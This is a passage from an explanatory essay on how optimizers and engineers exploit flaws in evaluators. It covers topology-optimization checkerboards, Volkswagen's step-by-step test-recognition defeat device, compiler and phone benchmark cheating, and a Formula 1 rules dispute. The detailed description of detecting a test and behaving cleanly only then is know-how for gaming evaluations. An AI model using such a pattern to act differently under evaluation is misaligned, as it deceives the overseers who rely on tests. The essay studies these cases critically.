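Without precautions, this process often produces checkerboard patterns, in which solid and empty squares alternate and the solid ones touch only at their corners. A real part like that would have almost no stiffness, because a contact with no width can't carry a load, but the pattern scores very well in the model.

To see why, imagine evenly stretching a large sheet of square elements with nodes at their corners. Half of the squares are solid, in a checkerboard pattern.

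1. In a four-node element, the movements of the corners determine the deformation of the whole square.
2. Suppose that every node moves just as it would in a completely solid sheet. Each solid square then deforms as it would in that sheet, and pulls on its corners with the same forces.
3. Two solid squares meet at each node, diagonally opposite each other. Their pulls are equal and opposite, so the node is in balance and the supposition in step 2 holds.
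4. Each solid square stores as much elastic energy as it would in the solid sheet, and the empty squares store none. The sheet therefore stores half as much energy for the same stretch, which means that it has half the stiffness.

If the same amount of material is spread evenly, every element has a density of one half. With *p* = 3, the stiffness is (1/2)³, or one eighth. In the model, the checkerboard is therefore four times as stiff as the even sheet, so the optimizer moves toward it. Díaz and Sigmund made this comparison in 1995 and, as Sigmund and Petersson report, concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness is artificially high.

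The error occurs in step 1. A real square held at two opposite corners would deform sharply near those corners, but a four-node element can't represent this. The exploit therefore resembles the one in which soft robots gained energy from their simulator's coarse time steps. The checkerboard exploit also depends on *p*. If *p* is 1, the checkerboard and the even sheet both have half the stiffness of solid material, so neither has an advantage. Engineers raised *p* to get rid of intermediate densities, which also gave the checkerboard an advantage over the even sheet.

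### When checkerboards appear

A checkerboard pattern gives an optimizer no advantage if a design that doesn't exploit the loophole scores equally well. The table compares the scores of several ways to use half the material, on a scale where solid material scores 1.

| Arrangement | Load | Stiffness in the model | Real stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even density, *p* = 3 | Any | 1/8 | Depends on what the density stands for |
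| Parallel bars | Along the bars | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Parallel bars | Across the bars | About 0 | About 0 |
| Checkerboard | Any | 1/2 | About 0 |

No arrangement of half the material can have more than half the stiffness. When the load acts in one direction, parallel bars reach this limit and are as stiff as the checkerboard appears to be. When it acts in several directions, no real arrangement reaches the limit, but the checkerboard still appears to, so it looks stiffer than any real arrangement.

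Checkerboards should therefore be most common where the stress acts in more than one direction. In *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), the pattern appeared, as predicted, where the shear stress was high in a beam fixed at one end. Shear amounts to tension along one diagonal and compression along the other. However, *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) shows a checkerboard in a bar compressed in only one direction. That study used a different method, in which the program chooses all the elastic properties of each element instead of just its density. Even in the density method, the program could settle on either pattern when the two tie.

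Nobody seems to have counted how many topology optimization runs end in a checkerboard, and an average across published runs would mostly reflect which set-ups researchers had chosen. In *HoneyTop90* (2022), a standard beam problem with *p* = 3 and no precautions gave checkerboards on both meshes with square elements and on neither of the two with hexagonal elements. The exploit rate was 100% in one set-up and zero in the other, although with only two runs in each. The set-up determines the result here, whereas with GenProg the random seed could determine whether a run ended in an exploit or a repair. Pedrini and colleagues report that their designs come out the same each time on the same hardware and software.

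### Ever finer holes

Refining the mesh can change the optimized design, when it should only give a more accurate version of the same one. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400, and the second design has a much more detailed structure. This happens because many small holes generally make a structure stiffer than a few large ones, for the same amount of material. There is then no best design, since a finer one would always be better, and only the size of the elements limits how fine the holes can get.

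The score is correct in this case, because the finer structure really would be stiffer, but compliance doesn't include the cost of manufacturing hundreds of thin bars. Whether the result exploits a loophole therefore depends on what the engineer wanted. It does if a workshop has to make the part. But when Rahmatalla and Swan (2004) optimized a bridge with a 1,000-meter span in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, the fine members suggested cables above the deck and columns below it. They warn that suppressing fine detail can remove useful ideas from an early design.

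Compliance also doesn't measure strength. Pedrini and colleagues optimized an L-shaped bracket, and the stiffest design concentrated stress at the inner corner, where a real bracket might crack. They then limited the peak stress to 30% below that of the first design. The new bracket had a rounded corner and was less stiff. Its compliance was 3.6% higher on the finer mesh and, depending on how the program solved its equations, 12% to 26.5% higher on the coarser one.

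### Hinges that turn too freely

Compliant mechanisms have no joints and move because parts of them bend. An optimizer can design one by maximizing how far its output moves. *SoRoTop* (2024), a guide to designing air-driven soft robots, states that the optimized mechanisms typically contain two solid regions that share a single node. In the model, the regions can rotate about that node without bending anything, so it acts as a perfect hinge. Real material always resists rotation to some extent, and a piece thin enough to resist very little is hard to manufacture and breaks easily.

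Checkerboards and hinges both depend on how the model treats contact at a single point, which transmits force well and also rotates freely. Optimizing for stiffness exploits the force transmission and produces checkerboards, while optimizing for movement exploits the free rotation and produces hinges.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to use elements with eight or nine nodes, which represent deformation more accurately and so make checkerboards look less stiff. However, they take much more computing time and don't always suffice. Sigmund and Petersson cite an example in which these elements prevented checkerboards only if *p* was below 2.29. If the checkerboard and the even sheet are equally stiff at that value, the checkerboard has about 20% of the stiffness of solid material, since (1/2)^2.29 ≈ 0.20. That is well below the 50% it has with four-node elements but still above the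 12.5% that an even sheet has when *p* is 3.

In a mesh of hexagonal elements, any two that meet at a corner also share an edge, so solid elements can't touch only at a point. Rahmatalla and Swan instead assigned densities to the nodes and let them vary smoothly across each element. This ruled out checkerboards, but on coarse meshes the designs contained layers and islands of material that were hard to interpret. These faded as the mesh became finer, but the number of thin bars grew. Better elements correct the error in the evaluator, but the optimizer can still improve its score by making ever finer holes.

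Filters deal with both. In the version that Sigmund proposed in the 1990s, the program replaces the sensitivity of each element with a weighted average over its neighborhood:

new sensitivity of element *k* = Σ *H*ᵢ ρᵢ *s*ᵢ / (ρₖ Σ *H*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the original sensitivity of element *i*, and the weight *H*ᵢ is the filter radius minus the distance between the two elements, or zero for elements beyond the radius. The averaging smooths out the sharp differences between neighboring elements that a checkerboard depends on, and it also removes bars much thinner than the radius. The filter therefore sets a minimum length scale, which an engineer can match to what a workshop can make.

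This takes little extra computing time, but the engineer has to choose the radius, and different radii can produce different designs. Filters also blur the edges of the structure, as Stankiewicz, Dev and Steinmann (2026) note in *Deblurring structural edges in variable thickness topology optimization via density-gradient-informed projection*. At first, nobody had proved that a filtered design solved any well-defined problem. Sigmund and Petersson wrote of such rules of thumb that "one simply produces pictures that people want to see". Bourdin addressed this in 2001 by applying the filter within the equations for the structure's balance of forces, as he describes in *How to make sense of the filtering techniques in topology optimization*. This let him prove that a best design exists and that the computed designs converge as the mesh gets finer. Papadopoulos has since proved that the computed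 designs can approach every isolated optimum, including those that are only better than similar designs, without checkerboards.

An alternative is to limit the perimeter, the total length of all edges, including the edges of holes. This prevents endless refinement, and mathematicians proved early on that a best design then exists. But it still allows very thin bars in places. Engineers also have to find a suitable limit by experiment, and if they set it too low, the problem may have no solution. Sigmund and Petersson also describe a limit on how quickly the density can change from one element to the next. This limit makes checkerboards arbitrarily weak, but it can add as many as two constraints per element, which they considered too slow for practical use.

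A filter alone doesn't prevent hinges, so engineers use a robust formulation, which Sigmund introduced in 2009 and Wang and colleagues developed further in 2011, according to *Topology Optimization and 3D printing of Large Deformation Compliant Mechanisms* (2020). The program derives three versions of each candidate: the intended one, an eroded one with every solid region thinner, and a dilated one with every solid region thicker. Each candidate gets the score of its worst version. If a mechanism relies on a very thin hinge, erosion cuts the hinge and gives the candidate a poor score.

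Pedrini and colleagues tested this on a force inverter, a mechanism whose output moves in the opposite direction to its input. They optimized one inverter in the standard way and another with the robust formulation, then eroded both. The standard inverter had also gone through a filter.

| Number of elements | Movement that the standard inverter lost | Movement that the robust inverter lost |
|---|---|---|
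| 0.2 million | 24% | 0.5% |
| 4.2 million | 98% | 1.7% |
| 33.5 million | 99.6% | 2.0% |

Before the runs, they had predicted that the standard inverter would lose more than half of its movement on the first two meshes, but this was wrong for the coarsest one. The loss may have grown on finer meshes because they leave room for thinner hinges. On the finest mesh, the robust version took 309 minutes to compute and the standard one 125.

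Robust designs also perform somewhat worse if manufacturing goes perfectly. On the 4.2-million-element mesh, Pedrini and colleagues' robust beam had 6.3% more compliance than the standard beam as designed, but 31% less after erosion. On the coarsest mesh, it had 9.0% more as designed and 5% less after erosion. Robust optimization can take much less computation for stiff parts like these than for mechanisms. *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (2020) points out that the eroded version of a stiff part is always the least stiff, so the program can score that one and skip the other two. In a force inverter, either the eroded or the dilated version may be the worst, so the program can't take this shortcut.

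### People who trusted the same kind of model

An engineer drawing a bracket by hand would be unlikely to propose a checkerboard of squares that touch only at their corners, since no workshop could make it. Engineers' prior knowledge protects against this exploit less reliably when they inspect a program's design than when they draw their own. According to Sigmund and Petersson, researchers who saw checkerboards in their results used to believe they were some kind of optimal microstructure. They may have believed this because very fine structures really can be stiffer.

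Software can also hide checkerboards. Sigmund and Petersson warned in 1998 that many commercial programs automatically smoothed their output images, which can make a checkerboard look like an ordinary gray area. Checking the result in a second program is little help if both use the same elements, because a weakness in the elements would affect both. When Pedrini and colleagues gave their program the same type of element as the commercial program Ansys, the calculated movements agreed to within about four parts in ten billion, which shows that both programs solve the same equations correctly. With their program's usual element, the peak stress differed by up to 4.6%.

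Engineers have also relied on a faulty finite-element model without using an optimizer. In August 1991, the builder Norwegian Contractors was testing the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform by partly submerging it in a Norwegian fjord. The base flooded and sank within minutes in 230 meters of water, as Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas*. Nobody died, but SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

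The base consisted of 24 round concrete cells, four of which extended upward as shafts. Where cells met, their walls enclosed a triangular space called a tricell, and one of the tricell walls had failed. SINTEF traced the failure to an inaccurate finite-element model, which had underestimated the shear stresses by 47%. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) lists the arrangement of the steel reinforcement as a second cause. Norwegian Contractors reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation and confirmed it by testing eight full-scale sections, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

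Better inspection might have caught the error. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, published an exercise for engineers based on the accident. *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* notes that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be, and another version of the exercise includes hand calculations among the ways to work out the forces there. A hand calculation is a more independent check than a second program because it doesn't rely on finite elements.

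The Sleipner accident was an ordinary error, since the designers were not searching for designs that the model overrated. It also can't show how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many structures were designed with equally bad calculations but have enough spare strength to survive. Still, the error caused the failure through a choice that resembles optimization, which was to leave out steel. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel bars that strengthen concrete against shear, because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. With stirrups higher up the wall, or with certain other bars about half a meter longer, the tricell could have withstood the pressure of roughly another 20 meters of water.

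The designers had left out steel where the model showed little need for it. An optimizer applies the same reasoning to every element, hundreds of times in a row. A person who does this once makes a mistake only if the model happens to be wrong at that spot, but an optimizer that does it repeatedly tends to find the spots where the model is wrong.

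## Vehicle emissions tests

Engineers who have to get a car through an emissions test know exactly how it differs from ordinary driving, because regulators publish the test in advance. The designers of the Sleipner platform, by contrast, didn't know where their model was wrong. Cheating on these tests is the best-documented example of people exploiting an evaluator, thanks to guilty pleas, court cases and road measurements.

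### How a test cycle works

In most countries, a manufacturer must show that a new model passes an emissions test before selling it. The test uses a chassis dynamometer, which keeps the car stationary while its wheels turn. A driver follows a test cycle, a schedule that sets the car's speed at every moment, and instruments measure the exhaust. The American city cycle FTP-75 lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometers, with frequent stops and an average speed of 34 kilometers per hour.

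Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators standardize and publish the test cycle so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. But manufacturers then also know what the car will be doing at each moment of the test. Engineers can tune the engine to run cleanly at the speeds and temperatures in the cycle and care less about emissions under other conditions. They can also write software that recognizes the test and switches the car to a cleaner mode, a practice known as "cycle beating". Ofria's digital organisms similarly evolved to stop copying themselves in response to the fixed inputs of his test.

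Laboratories used to run emissions tests with the air conditioning off, which gave carmakers a simple way to detect when a car wasn't being tested. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors set its Cadillacs to switch to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

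US law defines a defeat device as any control that makes the emissions system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include cases where the test itself substantially includes those conditions or the engine needs the control to prevent damage.

### Truck engines in 1998

In October 1998, seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the emissions test but turned off their emission controls during highway driving, when they produced up to three times the current level of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* puts the manufacturers' combined share of the US market at 95%.

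The manufacturers denied breaking the law and said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. The test simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Truckinginfo, and the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. An engine can do that without detecting a test, by responding to conditions the test leaves out. But an EPA official quoted in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA* described software that sensed timing, speed and temperature, and kept NOx down only in conditions similar to the test. A British court had to consider the same distinction 28 years later.

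The total penalty was $83.4 million, which the EPA said was then the largest civil penalty ever for breaking environmental law. That is about $64 per engine, although the manufacturers' total costs were more than $1 billion. Cummins, one of the seven manufacturers, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over new claims about defeat devices, according to Local News Matters.

The settlement also led to better inspection. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) describes emissions standards for engines in actual use as one outcome of the settlement. As part of the settlement, a team at West Virginia University pioneered portable instruments that could measure a vehicle's exhaust on the road. Kappanna and Daniel Carder, another engineer from the university, later helped expose Volkswagen.

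### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's defeat device from the software in its engine computers and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, which made the computers, called the function the "acoustic condition". It worked by elimination:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within wide limits, it assumed that a test might be under way and put the engine in test mode.
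2. It kept track of the time and the distance the car had covered.
3. It compared them with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a certain test cycle could have covered by that time.
4. If the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip.
5. Once it had ruled out every cycle, it switched the engine to road mode.

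Misclassifying an ordinary trip as a test did little harm, because the car would just run cleanly for longer than necessary, but missing a real test could have exposed the device. Volkswagen's software had no curves for detecting tests before about May 2007. Later versions had seven pairs, and eventually ten.

Road mode changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculating more gas reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the exhaust filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, rather than the required 120,000. On larger engines, which Audi developed, the software reduced the dose of a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. That allowed a smaller tank and left more trunk space, according to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea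 agreement with the US Department of Justice.

In 2012, exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They changed the software to start cars in road mode and switch to test mode when it detected a test. They also activated a check for steering wheel movement, because the wheel isn't turned during a dynamometer test.

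Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States. It has admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles in total and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. This comes to about €2,900 per vehicle.

### Three cars on the road

The study that exposed Volkswagen was small. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organization, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 for it, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For the study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through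 the standard test in a state laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a hilly route |

The engines were already warm when the road measurements began, so the extra pollution of a cold start can't explain the difference. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they tested.

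The drive served as a held-out test, but it didn't reveal the cause. From 2014, California's regulators and the EPA questioned Volkswagen and ran more tests, while Volkswagen employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, about 17 months after Volkswagen learned of the drive's results, an employee disobeyed instructions and told a regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer.

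### Who knew at Volkswagen

According to the statement of facts, selling diesel cars in the United States was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen, so its engineers had to design an engine that met stricter NOx limits from 2007 and still attracted enough customers. Several supervisors realized that they couldn't do both.

The engineers borrowed the idea for the device from Audi. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle beating and could "absolutely not be used" in that form for the American project. That fall, junior engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. After a briefing in November, the head decided to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The next head approved the project again in October 2007, after a contentious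 meeting.

More managers learned of the device in 2012, when engineers explained their theory about the failing exhaust hardware. Two senior managers, one of them responsible for quality and product safety, told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Some employees raised concerns again over the steering-wheel check and asked their superiors to decide. One of the two managers approved the check in April 2013. All the supervisors in the statement ranked below Volkswagen's management board, so the statement doesn't establish what the board knew.

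Internal reviewers therefore found the exploit several times but never stopped it. The people who could have rejected it were also responsible for getting the engine to market. IAV, an engineering company that helped design the software, was hardly more independent, because Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer. IAV's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice describes a two-day meeting in February 2007 at which engineers from both companies discussed whether they could produce an engine that met the emissions limits. Work on the device continued after the meeting.

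Human priors may prevent accidental exploits much better than deliberate ones. Volkswagen's engineers understood the purpose of the emissions test, but they also knew how regulators measured emissions, so they could easily design an exploit without trying thousands of candidates.

### How common were defeat devices?

Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software for code that compared a trip with known test cycles, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. Nearly all the versions came from the Volkswagen group, so the results don't show how common such devices are across the industry. They also examined the Fiat 500X by hand and found a simpler device. After the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test, the software cleaned the NOx-trapping catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.

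Tests that governments and independent organizations ran on European diesel cars after the scandal provide a broader estimate. The ICCT (2023) found "suspicious" NOx levels, which indicated that a prohibited device was likely, in at least 77% of tests. Governments had run about 1,400 tests under controlled conditions, and the share of suspicious results was 85% for cars built to the older Euro 5 standard, according to Ghana News Agency's *Tests show European diesel cars have suspiciously high emissions*. "Extreme" levels, which indicated that a device was almost certainly present, occurred in 40 to 75% of cases.

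These figures depend on what counts as a prohibited defeat device. The ICCT followed the European Union's top court, which reads the ban broadly. In July 2026, Britain's High Court read similar rules much more narrowly in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. The summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) defines a defeat device as one that senses some feature of the test and is meant to make the emission controls work better during the test. Controls that simply work less well outside test conditions don't qualify. Both sides agreed that the cars didn't have to meet the test's emissions limits on the road.

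The judge examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Three had prohibited devices, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that most of the cars would have had one under the broader reading. Most of the individual allegations would still have failed. The proportions differ because the claimants made several allegations about some cars, and a car counts if any one of them succeeds.

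| Solutions counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 926 versions of engine software, nearly all Volkswagen's | Code that compares a trip with test cycles | 44% |
| Tests of European diesel cars | Suspicious NOx level | At least 77% |
| 20 sample cars in the British case | Device meant to respond to the test | 15% |
| The same 20 cars | EU court's broader reading | More than half |

The British rule resembles a definition that counts only deliberate cheating, while the EU's is closer to one that counts outcomes. If the purpose of the test was clean air on ordinary roads, lawful tuning can also exploit a loophole. But a high reading on the road doesn't prove that a particular design choice caused it. The High Court found none of the methods for isolating one control's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory.

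The claimants' lawyers said they would seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026), so the dispute over which devices are lawful in Britain may continue.

### The gap in fuel use

Official fuel figures also come from a laboratory cycle, and they have drifted away from what drivers experience. Researchers usually express the gap as

gap = (fuel used on the road / official fuel use) − 1

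Auto Express' *Gap between official and real-world fuel economy grows to 42 per cent* describes an ICCT analysis of more than a million vehicles in eight European countries. The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown from 9% in 2001 to 42%, which means a car rated at 5 liters per 100 kilometers actually uses 7.1. Drivers always use some fuel in ways the test doesn't cover, but their habits probably didn't change enough to explain such a large increase. Manufacturers had a strong reason to tune cars to the test cycle because they had to meet limits on official carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, which rise and fall with fuel use.

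Europe began replacing its old test cycle with a more realistic one, WLTP, in September 2017. According to New Mobility News (2024), this cut the gap between official and real-world fuel use in 2018 from 33% to 8%. A new test can narrow the gap by raising the official figures, even if no car uses less fuel. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that the ICCT had already warned that loopholes in the new test could widen the gap again.

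The gap between official and on-road CO₂ emissions widened between 2018 and 2022, as official values fell by 7.3% but road emissions fell by only 2.3%. Starting from a gap of 8%, that implies a gap of about 14% by 2022 (1.08 × 0.977 / 0.927 − 1). More recent figures, based partly on fuel meters built into about 8 million cars, show a 20% gap for conventional cars, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

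| Period | Official test | Gap for conventional cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 9% |
| Mid-2010s | Old cycle | 42% |
| 2018 | Old cycle | 33% |
| 2018 | New cycle | 8% |
| 2022 | New cycle | About 14% |
| Cars registered up to 2023 | New cycle | 20% |

The studies covered different groups of cars and used different data, so the fall from 42% to 33% may not be real, and the new meters may account for part of the latest rise. New Mobility News (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023, official CO₂ emissions for all new cars fell by 28% and road emissions by 15%, but road emissions from combustion cars fell by only 1%.

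Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reports that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the United States than in Europe, and that the ICCT considered the fuel figures given to American buyers very accurate on average. Many of the same manufacturers sell cars in both markets, which suggests that the test matters more than the engineers' attitudes.

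Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap between official and road emissions, even without software that recognizes a test. Their official rating is based on the assumption that they run on grid electricity far more than they do in practice. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an analysis of 220,000 cars by the campaign group Transport & Environment. Cars registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO₂ per kilometer on the road, against an official 24. The figures for cars registered in 2023 were 138 and 28, so road emissions rose while the official figure fell. The EU plans to correct the assumption further in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel that step.

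### What on-road testing changed

European officials knew about the NOx problem before the Volkswagen scandal. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, had drawn attention to it since 2012. The centre blamed both weak tests and weak enforcement. The Commission was already preparing to test cars on public roads with portable instruments. The EU introduced these tests between 2017 and 2019, and cars then had to keep NOx within a limit on the road as well as in the laboratory.

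The ICCT's figure of at least 77% is a baseline because the diesel cars in its study predated on-road testing. There is no later figure on the same scale. The closest evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre (2024), which tested newer cars in 2023. It found relatively high NOx emissions from one diesel car at high altitude, where the car stopped recirculating exhaust gas. It traced all the high emissions it found to special control strategies, which national authorities had checked and, in principle, approved.

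Other changes at about the same time may explain part of this apparently large improvement. Europe introduced the new laboratory cycle, Volkswagen's penalties showed how expensive cheating could be, and the EU's top court clarified which devices were illegal. CO₂ offers a rough comparison, because the same manufacturers faced the new laboratory cycle in the same years but no limit on the gap between laboratory and road emissions. That gap shrank when the test changed and then grew again. This is some evidence that a limit on road emissions is more effective than a better laboratory test, although NOx and fuel use involve different engineering problems.

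The EU now collects fuel data from cars in ordinary use. According to the European Environment Agency, the 2024 data came from 58 manufacturers and 22 member states, and the Commission uses it to track how well the official test represents real driving. Because this measurement continues whenever someone drives the car, engineers can't prepare the car for a particular half hour of testing.

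## Computer benchmarks and racing rules

Computer makers and racing teams also know in advance how their machines will be tested. Testers run a benchmark, a standard set of programs, to compare the speed of different computers, and buyers use the results to choose between them. In racing, the rule book lists what officials will measure and how. Benchmark organizations forbid tuning a product to the test, whereas tuning a car to the rules is part of a racing engineer's job.

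### How to tune a computer to a benchmark

Many server makers publish results from SPEC CPU 2017, a set of benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Under its rules, SPEC supplies the source code of 43 programs, and testers may change very little of it (SPEC, 2020). Testers supply the computer and the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC's tools run each program two or three times and check that its output is correct.

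The score depends on the compiler as well as the processor, because some compilers produce faster code than others. Most improvements to a compiler speed up many programs. But its developers can study a benchmark's code and data, find a shortcut that works only for that benchmark, and build it into the compiler. The benchmark then runs faster and still gives the right output, but customers' programs run no faster.

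Makers of graphics drivers and phones can also exploit benchmarks. A driver could recognize a benchmark and replace some of the requested work with something easier. *What do we have from benchmarks?* (asawicki.info, 2014) reports that the benchmark company Futuremark prohibits this and has removed some devices from its rankings for the simpler trick of recognizing the benchmark and running the chip at a higher frequency.

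### The Intel compiler

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results obtained with an Intel compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, says that the compiler used advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one benchmark, xalancbmk, through a transformation with "narrow applicability". Xalancbmk converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC did not describe the transformation.

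SPEC's note refers to rule 1.4, under which a legitimate optimization must:

- produce correct code for a wider class of programs than SPEC's own, and make them faster
- have the vendor's recommendation for such a class
- be generally available, documented and supported
- be safe, if testers use it for "base" results, which apply the same settings to a whole suite

The Intel shortcut did not meet the requirement to be useful beyond SPEC's programs. SPEC admits it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between an optimization that happens to help its benchmarks and one that targets them. It has firmer rules against cruder methods, such as putting the names of a benchmark's files or routines into compiler settings.

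ServeTheHome compared a flagged result with one for a slightly faster Intel processor and a newer compiler that lacked the shortcut. The newer system scored higher on nine of the suite's ten programs and lower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimated that the shortcut had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. That is plausible even if the effect on xalancbmk was large, because the overall score is the geometric mean of the ten programs' scores. Doubling the speed of one program raises it by about 7% (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07).

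SPEC has no independent auditors. It assumes that testers are honest and has other members review results before it publishes them. Reviewers passed thousands of affected results, perhaps because they saw correct output and permitted settings. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at SPEC. By then, Intel had released a compiler version without the shortcut. SPEC kept the old results in its database with the note attached and said it would publish no more results that used the optimization.

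SPEC's result numbers allow a rough estimate of the exploit rate. SPEC (2024) gave the number 42966 to a result from April 2024. If SPEC numbers its results without gaps, about 6% of all results up to then carried the note. The share must have been higher among Intel systems from 2022 and 2023, when most of the affected results appeared. But the affected results all depended on one shortcut in one compiler, and the server makers who ran the tests may not have known about it. The figure therefore measures how widely a single exploit spread, like the share of mice that carry the *t* haplotype.

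### Phones that recognized a test

A phone usually runs its processor below full speed to save power and limit heat. Some phones, like cars with defeat devices, have behaved differently when they detected a test. Shimpi and Klug (2013) report in *They're (Almost) All Dirty* that when Samsung's Galaxy S4 detected certain benchmarks, one version raised its temperature limits, which let its graphics processor run at a higher maximum frequency. *Nearly All Mobile Device Makers Cheat on Benchmarks, Except Apple and Motorola* reports that the phone also set its main processor to its highest speed, and that LG, HTC and ASUS used the same tactic.

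The investigation by Shimpi and Klug for the technology site AnandTech is the closest thing to an audit of the industry. *Nearly All Mobile Device Makers Cheat on Benchmarks, Except Apple and Motorola* (2013) quotes their finding that every manufacturer AnandTech had worked with, except Apple and Motorola, had shipped at least one device that cheated on benchmarks. That is a very high rate per manufacturer, but the rate per phone model could be much lower, because a company was counted even if only one of its models cheated.

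The manufacturers gained little. AnandTech, quoted by 9to5Mac, estimated gains of up to 5% on processor tests and less than 10% on graphics tests. It thought the manufacturers would find it less painful to stop and demand better chips from their suppliers.

A benchmark score can mislead without any deception. In 2026, Intel released a tool that rewrites the instructions of particular programs to make them run faster on its chips. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reports that the tool raised some scores in Primate Labs' benchmark, Geekbench 6, by up to 40%, and the overall score by up to 8%. Geekbench was one of the few programs the tool supported. However, HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* points out that Intel had told reviewers about this and left the tool off by default.

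Intel says its iBOT tool reorganizes instructions without skipping any. According to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*, tests by Primate Labs, the maker of Geekbench, found 14.6 times as many vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) with the tool on, so it seems to do more than change their order. Users who turn it on do get more speed in the programs it supports, but Primate Labs objected that it supported too few for the score to represent ordinary use. A month after its first warning, Primate Labs released a version of Geekbench that detects the tool and marks the result as invalid, as Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* reports.

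### Half a millimeter in a Formula 1 engine

Racing rules often set a limit and a procedure for checking it. A design can pass the check and still exceed the limit on the track if conditions there differ. Formula 1 officials, for example, test how far a car's wings bend while the car is standing still. Hughes (2026) writes in *Advantage Mercedes?* that every team builds wings that pass this test and then bend further under the greater loads of driving.

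In 2026, a similar dispute arose over engines. A piston compresses the fuel and air in a cylinder before they ignite. The compression ratio compares the volume of the cylinder when the piston is at the bottom with the volume when it is at the top:

ratio = (*V* + *v*) / *v*

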